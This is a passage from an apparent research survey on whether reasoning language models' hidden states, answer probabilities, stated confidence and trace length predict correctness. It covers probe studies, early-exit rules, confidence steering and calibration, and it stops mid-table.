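The probe trained on logic questions ranked AIME answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its confidence was off by 31 points on average. A likely cause is the change in how often the model is right. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for the AIME probe imply that only about 12% of the model's answers on AIME 2025 were correct, compared with 77% in its MATH training data. A probe trained on mostly correct answers will tend to be overconfident on a test where most are wrong.

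Transfer from mathematics to logic was poorer, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63 for the same model. Transfer also varied between models in ways that are hard to explain. With QwQ-32B, the probe trained on MATH did well on AIME (AUROC 0.87, ECE 0.07) but was close to chance on the much easier GSM8K (AUROC 0.55).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models acquire this information when they learn to write long traces, since a probe on the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH. However, the two probes used different units of text. The reasoning model supplied about six labelled chunks per training problem, while the chat model supplied one complete solution. The researchers also tested the reasoning model's probe on final answers only, which removes the difference in testing but not that probe's advantage in training data.

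### Stopping when the probe is confident

As a practical test, Zhang and colleagues replayed traces from R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH and stopped each at the first answer whose probability exceeded a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | – |
| Stop above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

A threshold of 0.80 gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens. The probe therefore helps choose where to stop. Compared with letting the model finish, it saves tokens but does not raise accuracy, which fits the small gains that even an oracle achieved in Zhou and colleagues' work. A live system would have to find the intermediate answers without Gemini.

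Problem difficulty alone could account for part of the saving. A probe that detected easy problems would stop the model early on them, where its first answer is usually right, and let it continue on hard ones.

### Prediction after four tokens

The argument that probes pick up a problem's difficulty is strongest at the start of a trace, before the model has done any mathematics. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, and on the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 1,500 problems came from MATH, half from levels 1 and 2 and half from levels 4 and 5. Each model wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable token, with a limit of 512 tokens. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with at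 most 0.59 for a baseline that combined the model's next-token uncertainty with the length of the text so far.

David concludes that the model assesses its own chances within a few tokens. But Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so easy problems make up 72.6% of its correct solutions and only 18.0% of its wrong ones. A score that records nothing except whether a problem is easy or hard would have an AUROC of

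0.726 × 0.820 + ½ × (0.726 × 0.180 + 0.274 × 0.820) ≈ 0.77

The first term counts pairs with a correct solution to an easy problem and a wrong solution to a hard one, and the second gives half credit for ties. A label that only marks problems as easy or hard could therefore account for most of the difference between 0.5 and 0.84. The 512-token limit probably strengthens the effect, since a hard problem that needs a longer trace counts as a failure.

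When David analyzed the easy and hard halves of the problems separately, the AUROC fell to 0.77 on the easy half and 0.72 on the hard half. Problems still vary in difficulty within each half. With only one attempt per problem, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the predictor detects that an attempt is going well or that the problem is likely to be solved.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also provides direct evidence that information about correctness exists before the trace begins. Its linear probes predict a model's success rate on MATH, GSM8K and AIME problems from hidden states taken before the model writes its first token. The difficulty they detect is specific to the model and differs systematically from human ratings, so a baseline built on human difficulty levels would miss some of it.

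### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A score that depends only on a problem's difficulty can't rank attempts at the same problem, so its AUROC within each problem is 0.5. A probe that ranks successful attempts above failed ones must be using something that differs between attempts, such as the chosen method, an arithmetic slip or the length of the text.

Bulut made this comparison using a public collection of 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems. A probe modelled on David's reached an AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens when attempts at different problems were pooled. On the 22 problems with a suitable mix of successes and failures, the same probe scored 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. This within-problem score stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The pooled score fell to about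 0.55 by the 32nd token. Bulut attributes the high early score to information about the question in the first few hidden states, which fades as the model writes.

Bulut also built a score based only on the share of other attempts at the same problem that succeeded. It reached 0.98 on the same attempts, and 0.873 on 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, where it was usually based on just one other attempt. Published probes typically score between 0.79 and 0.95, so a score in that range is not by itself evidence that a probe detects how an attempt is going.

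Bulut did find some information about the attempt by training probes specifically to detect it. With each problem's average hidden state subtracted, a new probe reached 0.556 at 32 tokens and slightly less later on. Separate probes for each problem did well early on for three of the 22 problems. In two of those three, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones, which suggests that the model had answered without reasoning first.

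Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clearer signal outside mathematics. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, on synthetic logic questions. The analysis used only attempts that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens. Across questions, a probe of the hidden states predicted correctness no better than token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the depth of the proof. But given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time.

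Kirin then found that the probe was probably detecting how soon the model would state its answer. In most pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner, and nearly all of the signal came from these pairs (76%, against 52% in the others). A classifier that used only the words of the first 48 tokens did equally well, so the signal seems to have been present in the text too.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared complete solutions to the same MATH-500 problems. In four ordinary chat models, wrong solutions had higher error scores than correct ones, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In the one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct solutions had slightly higher error scores, but the difference was well within chance. Only 14 problems in that comparison had both correct and wrong solutions, too few to rule out a real effect.

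| Work | Model and task | Text covered | AUROC across problems | Same-problem result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | First 4 tokens | 0.85 | AUROC 0.50 |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, logic | First 48 tokens | 0.68 | AUROC 0.74 |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | First 96 tokens | 0.63 | AUROC 0.53, unresolved |
| Yuan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | Whole trace | 0.85 | No reliable difference |

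Choosing the best of several attempts is a practical version of the same test, since all the candidates answer one problem. Yuan and colleagues drew 12 solutions per problem from the chat model Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the lowest error score. The chosen solution was correct for 62% of problems, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one solution was correct for 88% of problems. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe and majority voting did about equally well on factual questions. With 32 attempts per question by Qwen3-14B on the trivia set TriviaQA, the probe's choices were right 77.8% of the time and the majority's 77.1%, while a perfect selector would have reached 87.9%.

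None of these tests covers the intermediate answers that Zhang and colleagues studied. Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' scores would shrink substantially in a same-problem comparison, but has not tested this. The prediction could be wrong, because an intermediate answer comes after considerable reasoning, and a single trace can contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. A comparison within a trace would need to control for each answer's position, since later answers may be right more often.

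Two studies suggest that hidden states gain information about the attempt itself late in a trace. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, predicted correctness for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with an average AUROC of 0.63 from the first steps and 0.83 from the last ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracks two features related to uncertainty in Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA. Both features start at similar levels in right and wrong traces, then drop sharply near the end of the right ones only. A problem's difficulty doesn't change during a trace, so it can't easily explain a difference that develops partway through. But neither study compares attempts at the same problem, and signs of difficulty may become clearer in the text as the model works on a hard problem.

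### Decoding the answer itself

A probe can also predict which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on four-option questions, so the target was a letter from A to D. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither is a mathematics benchmark. Probes on a single token's hidden state did little better than chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's hidden state and combine all those so far, succeeded.

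On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict the final answer from near the start of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text, could not predict it until much later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer began at 90% or more and never fell below that. Boppana and colleagues call the rest of such a trace "performative", because the model keeps weighing options after its answer has become predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, it improved at about the same rate as Gemini. Competition mathematics is probably closer to this second case, because its problems also have to be worked out and allow little recall.

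The probe's confidence was well calibrated on both sets. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

A probe can score highly at decoding an answer without showing which answer the model will settle on. When a trace discusses several candidates, the hidden state just before a candidate's name must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on a synthetic puzzle with Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote out its working with its thinking mode off. They trained two probes on the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only solutions that ended correctly. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, while the other identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, against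 18.6% by chance. The final answer became easy to decode only a few tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion.

The pattern reversed when the researchers tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU with a probe that covered the whole trace so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate, which supports Boppana and colleagues' interpretation of a similar setting. The model, task and type of probe all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

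### Decodable information and belief

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness yet fail to exploit it". A probe cannot establish the first half of this claim. In the 7¹⁰⁰ example, the hidden state at the end of a trace must contain the answer, 8 or 9. A probe trained on many attempts at that one problem could learn that 9 is right and 8 is wrong, and so predict correctness perfectly. The information that 9 is right would come from the labels, and the model need not represent its answer as right or wrong.

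Testing on new problems rules out this shortcut, because 9 is not the answer to other problems. A probe can still rely on cues that carry over to new problems, such as difficulty, the length of the trace and the frequency of re-checking. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how well such cues predict correctness on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in thinking mode. Their hidden-state probe predicted the correctness of the final answer with an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier given eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states improved prediction, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful margin.

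A probe's apparent advantage over reading the text depends heavily on the choice of text classifier. Yuan and colleagues found that a probe on the first step of a solution scored 0.79 and a simple word-based classifier 0.59, and they took the gap as proof that models conceal their errors. In Kirin's first set of logic questions, a word-based classifier also trailed the probe, 0.64 to 0.76, but a fine-tuned language model given the same words reached 0.77. A weak text classifier can thus make information visible in the text look hidden. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a similar warning from a task that involved drawing conclusions from premises, where four simple measures of difficulty predicted success on new data better than any probe applied before the answer.

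Subhnil and colleagues found that different probes on the same hidden states can disagree about which failures look worst, although they should roughly agree if the model held a single verdict on each attempt. They sampled continuations along each wrong trace to separate two kinds of failure. In some traces, one step permanently reduced the chance of recovery to 10% or less, while in others the model could still have recovered at every point they checked. For the 8B model, the standard probe gave at least 50% confidence to 81% of the traces that one step had ruined, but to only 47% of the recoverable ones. It may partly have been detecting that the model had settled on an answer, right or wrong. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, rated the recoverable traces higher. The probes differed in their training procedure as well as their labels, so the labels alone may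 not explain the reversal.

A claim about belief also requires evidence that the model uses the information. Researchers can test this by changing the hidden states and seeing how the answers change, for example by steering the model along the direction that a probe has learned. Yuan and colleagues tried several such changes on chat models and got small, inconsistent gains at best. When they replaced half of each hidden state in a failing attempt with one from a successful attempt, a 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent. Such a crude edit would probably break the model whether or not it used the signal, so this result doesn't show whether it does.

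## Stated confidence and answer probability along the trace

Answer probability and stated confidence come directly from the model, so measuring them, unlike training a probe, requires no labelled answers. Researchers can therefore measure both at many points in a trace and follow how they change, even on problems without a known answer.

### Answer probability before each "Wait"

Hosseini and colleagues tracked answer probability through 480 traces by Nemotron-Nano-8B, 16 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Just before each "Wait", they had the model write a trial answer and computed c, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. When they sorted the trial answers by c into groups of about 1,700, answers with a higher c were correct more often. c was even more strongly linked to whether the trial answer matched the model's final answer. Gemma-4-E2B showed the same pattern.

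c tracks persistence better than correctness, which makes sense because a model that is firmly wrong gives its wrong answer a high probability and then keeps it. So Hosseini and colleagues don't treat c as a calibrated probability. Their groups also mix 30 problems of varying difficulty, so part of the link between c and correctness may come from easy problems, where the model is both confident and right.

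After c first reached 0.95, the model wrote a median of 1,766 further tokens, and many traces went on for more than 10,000. To see whether this extra work helped, the researchers gave each point a score U:

U = (1 if the final answer is correct, else 0) − (1 if the trial answer is correct, else 0)

The average of U over a group of points estimates the average gap between the final-answer probability and the current-answer probability, which is the accuracy that stopping would lose. This average fell sharply as c rose, and at high values of c, continuing added little accuracy on average.

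Stopping at the first high answer probability can still hurt performance. Hosseini and colleagues used AIME 2025 to test DEER, a published rule that ends the reasoning once answer probability reaches 0.95.

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopping at 0.95 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 35.0% | 24.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
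| gpt-oss-20b | 52.7% | 52.7% | none |

Qwen3-4B lost about 19 points (95% interval 9 to 29), and 10 points even on the much easier GSM8K. With gpt-oss-20b, the rule hardly ever cut a trace short. A reading of 0.95 therefore means different things in different models. The group averages probably look safer than the stopping rule because they include every later "Wait" in traces that have already settled, while the rule acts on the first high reading, which may not last.

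Once a trace is finished, a higher probability for the final answer can be a sign that the answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with the same weights and their reasoning mode on or off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, but lower ones when it was on. A finished trace has usually stated the answer already, so the model is largely copying it, and a wrong answer is as easy to copy as a right one. That could explain why the link between probability and correctness weakens, but not why it reverses.

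### Training a model to predict its own answer probability

Hosseini and colleagues then trained the four models to report c. In each round, a model wrote several traces for each of about 87 AIME problems from 2000 to 2023. The researchers cut each trace at up to 32 points, computed c at each point and rounded it up to the next multiple of 2%. They appended a sentence ending "my confidence in the answer so far is", followed by the percentage, and trained the model only on the percentage. The training did not use correct answers or reward brevity. In testing, the researchers did not ask the models about confidence, and the models did not mention it.

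All four models nonetheless wrote shorter traces. The results on AIME 2025 were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points, with 95% interval | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 42.5% | 45.6% | +3.1 ± 4.6 | −10.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 35.0% | 32.1% | −2.9 ± 3.0 | −17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2% | 58.8% | −0.4 ± 5.2 | −14.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.7% | 53.3% | +0.6 ± 4.3 | −9.8% |

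On GSM8K, the reductions ranged from 1.9% for Gemma to 25.4% for Qwen3-4B. Averaged over five benchmarks, including science and coding, they ranged from 10.3% to 19.2%. None of the accuracy changes on the two mathematics benchmarks was statistically significant, although the AIME intervals are wide enough to include a loss of several points. Outside mathematics, three of the twelve accuracy changes were drops whose intervals exclude zero. Gemma dropped on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b dropped on the coding test LiveCodeBench, all by between 1.8 and 2.9 points.

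To find out what shortened the traces, the researchers kept the procedure the same, changed the number the model had to predict, and measured the effect on AIME 2024.

| Training target | Change in tokens, Gemma-4-E2B | Change in tokens, Nemotron-Nano-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer probability | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| Position in the trace | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was correct | +5.9% | −2.9% |
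| Answer probabilities shuffled between examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |

Shuffling the numbers among the traces eliminated the token saving. Training on actual correctness also did worse than training on c, so the models probably did not save tokens by learning which answers were right. But the correctness target had only two values, which could have weakened its effect. The researchers also used these problems to choose which round of training to keep, and they give no intervals for this comparison.

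The models learned the task. Nemotron's reports came closer to c and spread over many levels instead of clustering on a few. But c is uncalibrated, so a model that predicts it perfectly will reproduce its errors. It is unclear why learning to report c shortens the reasoning. Models may already use some internal measure of confidence to decide when to stop, and training may strengthen it.

### One answer, proposed many times

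A model can produce a long trace without repeatedly changing its answer. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 traces from each of three 32-billion-parameter models. The problems came from three mathematics sets (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500) and two multiple-choice sets (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Another language model marked each answer proposal, defined as a sentence that gives an answer and after which the reasoning model could plausibly stop.

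| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Proposals per trace among these |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

The same is true of hard mathematics alone. On AIME 2026, 95%, 96% and 86% of the traces had one distinct answer. These shares probably overstate how settled the models were, because the researchers dropped traces that reached the token limit without an answer and did not count hedged guesses, such as "maybe the answer is 5", as proposals. A model can also change course several times before it proposes an answer.

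After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. If models stop when they become confident enough, the last proposal in a trace should usually get the highest rating. The rank correlation between the rating and being the last proposal was only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within traces. The highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57 rather than 1, because a graded rating can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome that is mostly "no".

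| Traces | Correlation, all proposals | Correlation within traces |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Ending correctly | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ending wrongly | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The correlation within traces was somewhat higher on AIME 2026, at 0.23 to 0.32. In a trace with one distinct answer, every proposal is equally right or wrong, so a rise in confidence can only reflect the checking between proposals. When the answer was wrong, the models' confidence rose little before they stopped. Factors other than confidence evidently also end traces. Cheng and colleagues mention some in which the model, in something like resignation, settles on an answer because it has already spent so long on the problem.

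### Steering along a confidence direction

A correlation can't show whether confidence affects stopping. To test this, Cheng and colleagues changed the models' hidden states. They split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 with high ratings and 100 with low ones, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the confidence question. The confidence direction is the difference between the two averages:

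v = mean hidden state (high ratings) − mean hidden state (low ratings)

Steering means adding a multiple of v to a hidden state, which moves it towards the states that go with high ratings, or subtracting one, which does the opposite. Within each model, directions taken from different benchmarks were very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. The proposals ranked in nearly the same order when the rating scale was 1 to 100, or "low", "medium" and "high".

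The researchers then applied v at the end of answer proposals, without asking about confidence. Normally, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" follows more than half of the proposals in the middle of a trace and at most about 2% of the final proposals. Adding v at a single token lowered the probability of such a word by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting v raised it by 36 to 42 points.

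Steering more gently by adding v at every token after a mid-trace proposal shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about four proposals. Subtracting v added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case. Rewriting the proposal in more confident words had much less effect than steering on whether the next word was "Wait" or similar.

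Cheng and colleagues also built a stopping direction from the difference between last proposals and earlier ones. They steered both ways along each direction and measured the distance between the two results.

| Model | Direction | Range in probability of a backtracking word | Range in stated confidence (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Stopping | 0.56 | 1.1 |
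| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Stopping | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Stopping | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changes both stopping and stated confidence, while the stopping direction, which pushes the model towards or away from writing "Wait", mostly changes stopping and hardly affects stated confidence. This suggests that stated confidence doesn't just reflect whether the model is about to write "Wait". The two directions are almost perpendicular. The words closest to the confidence direction include "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the stopping direction is close to words such as "But" and "However". The stopping direction therefore seems to act on the choice of the next word, and the confidence direction on something that influences that choice.

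High ratings also tend to come late in a trace, so v might encode position. Cheng and colleagues built another version of v from high and low ratings at similar positions. This matching removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking words.

Steering raises a model's confidence without giving it new evidence, which can lower accuracy. Mild steering from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20% across the five benchmarks, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or six fewer correct traces out of 120. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model became overconfident at early steps where going back would have helped. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering raised Olmo's accuracy to 79.2%. The same delay did not help R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which scored 63.3% without steering, 60.8% with steering from the first token and 58.3% with delayed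 steering, so these small differences are hard to interpret.

Steering also can't show that a model uses the direction v when nobody intervenes. In Olmo and Qwen3, the position of unmodified hidden states along v correlated with stopping (0.49 and 0.64, respectively). In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the correlation was zero, even though steering worked well on that model.

### Where in the trace the signal lies

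Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for information about correctness in the model's confidence in each token as it writes. They sampled 128 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, and did the same for MATH and MMLU. At each token i, they took the 20 most probable candidates and computed

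cᵢ = −(1/20) × Σ log Pᵢ(j), for j from 1 to 20

When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very small probabilities, which makes cᵢ large. cᵢ measures the model's confidence in its next token, which may only be the end of a word, and not its confidence in any particular answer.

The researchers trained a small network to predict from these numbers alone whether a trace would end correctly, and tested it on new questions. Its predictions from 64-token windows were generally better the closer the window was to the end of the trace. The last part of a trace also gave better predictions than an equally long part from the beginning. This fits the late changes in hidden states that some probe studies found. The useful signal therefore comes after the model has generated most of the tokens, and the last tokens may include the final answer.

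Liu and colleagues used the network's scores to weight a vote among the 128 traces, which improved accuracy only slightly. On MATH, accuracy rose from 94.67% to 94.93%, less than one extra question out of the 300 in the test set, and the gains on GSM8K and MMLU were about two questions each. On the logic questions of ReClor, the network's predictions were only slightly better than chance for this model, though they were better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

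Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, studied the route by which a model becomes certain of its answer. After each step of a solution, Zhao sampled five short completions and measured how much their answers varied, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of the completions that give answer a. If all five agree, H is 0. If four agree and one differs, H is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. Zhao called a solution monotone if H never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

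| Problems | Share of solutions that were monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 300 problems | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

Accuracy also fell as the number of rises in entropy increased. On MATH-500 it was 63.7% with no rises, 43.4% with one and 24.2% with two. The total drop in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness in the 300-problem run (−0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the curve matters, rather than its overall fall.

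Difficulty may explain part of this contrast. On an easy problem, the five completions may agree from the start, which gives a monotone solution with no drop. Zhao tried to control for difficulty using the length of the solution, the length of the question and the agreement among three full attempts, and monotone solutions still had about 2.4 times the odds of being correct. The exact entropy of the final answer falls on average as a trace grows, but it can rise when the model discovers a real mistake, so a rise in entropy isn't always a bad sign.

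The evidence has several weaknesses. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is not a reasoning model, and its solutions had at most 512 tokens. With five samples, one stray answer raises H from 0 to 0.50, and longer solutions have more chances to produce one. The accuracy gap was 21.9 points in the original 300-problem run but averaged 9.1 points in three further runs with different random seeds. Overall accuracy was 63% in the original run but about 90% on the full GSM8K test, a difference too large to be chance, so the two runs are not directly comparable. Even in the original run, 31.2% of the monotone solutions were wrong.

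Using a confidence measure based on token probabilities, Zhao also reports that ECE rose from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. But the confidence measure was almost constant, with all 300 values at the first step between 0.80 and 0.82, and only longer solutions have an eighth step. The rise may simply mean that problems with long solutions are harder.

### Stated confidence after the model voices doubt

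A reader might expect a model's stated confidence to fall when it writes "let me recheck". Hosseini and colleagues measured answer probability before each "Wait" but not immediately after it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the moments before and after in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the same model trained further to calibrate its confidence.

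The researchers cut the trace twice for each expression of doubt, once just before it and once at the end of its sentence. They attached the model's original final answer to both versions and calculated the confidence from the probabilities of the possible ratings. The two confidence values differed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for VL-Calibration-4B. Neither model's confidence fell systematically between the two cuts.

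In another test, they hid the whole trace from the model before it rated its confidence. Averaged over ten benchmarks, this lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised VL-Calibration-4B's by 0.01. Yet the calibration training had reduced ECE from 0.43 to 0.12. A model can apparently become well calibrated by recognizing which kinds of questions it tends to get right, without relying much on its reasoning about the question at hand.

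These results are relevant to text mathematics but not conclusive. Six of the ten benchmarks are mathematical, and Yang and colleagues cite a study of text-only models in which swapping the answer hardly changed stated confidence. However, the problems involve images, and both models are small. In a test that replaced parts of the trace, changing the reasoning affected Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence more than changing the image description did. In text mathematics the trace contains only reasoning, so confidence might depend on the trace more.

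The doubt test also has a limitation that would apply to text. Attaching the original final answer makes the model rate an answer it may not have reached yet, so the reading is neither the current-answer probability nor the final-answer probability. The second cut also comes before the model has done the check it announces. If a model writes "Wait" 20 times in a typical trace, including traces that end correctly, one more "Wait" is weak evidence of an error, and even an exact forecast might barely change. A fairer test would compare confidence before the doubt with confidence after the check is finished.

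Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that stated confidence in text mathematics depends somewhat on the trace, since it tends to be higher at the last proposed answer than at earlier ones, at least in traces that end correctly. Confidence could rise slowly over many checks and still respond little to any single expression of doubt.

### Trace length as a confidence signal

Trace length is easy to measure and requires no access to the model's probabilities. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that shorter traces are more likely to lead to correct answers, and argued that this signal emerges only after reasoning training. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with six reasoning models built on the same family, using ten datasets of mostly factual and multiple-choice questions.

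For the reasoning model OpenThinker2-32B, trace length had an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on the hard questions of SuperGPQA to 0.81 on TriviaQA. Averaged over the datasets, length scored within two or three points of stated confidence (on a 100-point scale) in every model. The two signals overlap only partly, and adding them together after putting them on the same scale gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons with the 32-billion-parameter models.

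Devic and colleagues report that longer traces contain more "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the model's choice of next token is typically very uncertain. The number of times the 50 most uncertain tokens appeared in OpenThinker2-32B's traces predicted correctness about as well as trace length did, with an average AUROC of 0.74. On several datasets, the count of "maybe" alone did nearly as well.

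Hard problems require longer solutions and have more wrong answers, so difficulty alone could explain the link between length and correctness. The researchers therefore grouped 10,000 questions from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, by a difficulty rating from GPT-4o. Length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. But a problem that GPT-4o rates as average may be unusually hard for another model, so problems in the same group still differ in difficulty. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would remove these differences.

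GRPO's original objective divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long wrong attempt receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This known bias could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH with and without the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.56 before training to 0.585 with the division and 0.59 without it. The signal can therefore improve without the bias, although the improvement in this experiment was small.

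Althoubi disputes the broader claim that length is informative because of reasoning training. The study covers eight attempts at each of 1,171 problems, with Qwen3 in both modes and with models from the Olmo and Gemma families. On multiple-choice questions, Althoubi reproduced Devic and colleagues' numbers. On open-ended mathematics, length was no more informative with Qwen3's reasoning mode on than with it off. The strongest result for length came from a model without reasoning training. Althoubi concludes that the difference comes from the answer format. This is probably because any model's solution to an open-ended problem gets longer when the problem requires more work, while an ordinary model can explain a multiple-choice answer in a few sentences whether the question is easy or hard.

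Qwen3's two modes share weights that have been through reasoning training, so comparing them can't by itself rule out an effect of that training. The result from the model without such training is better evidence against Devic and colleagues' claim, at least for mathematics. Their evidence mostly concerns other kinds of questions, so both findings can be true. Reasoning training may make length informative on multiple-choice questions, while on open-ended mathematics length was already informative without it.

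Partway through a trace, the number of tokens so far gives only a minimum for its final length. A trace that has already run much longer than usual is more likely to end in a wrong answer, but early on, length doesn't indicate whether a trace will finish soon or continue for thousands of tokens.

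## Whether more reasoning improves or worsens calibration

Some researchers report that reasoning makes models better calibrated, and others report that it makes them overconfident. Often they compared different things. "More reasoning" covers at least four comparisons, and a result from one may not hold for another.

### Four comparisons

Some studies compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same family. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for stated confidence in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, and Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) did it for several confidence measures in vision-language models in *The Cost of Reasoning*. The two models can differ in more than output length because reasoning training also changes the weights.

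Other studies compare the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which they increase by raising the token budget or prompting the model to do more work. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial reasoning models this way. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used climate and health questions, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) used short trick questions.

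Researchers can also compare traces that happen to be long with traces that happen to be short, as Devic and colleagues did. Long traces tend to come from hard problems, so this comparison mixes the effect of more reasoning with the effect of difficulty.

Finally, researchers can measure confidence at successive points in a single attempt, as Yoon and colleagues and Welch and colleagues also did. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured it once before the model solved a problem and once after.

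| Comparison | Work | Mathematics tested | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
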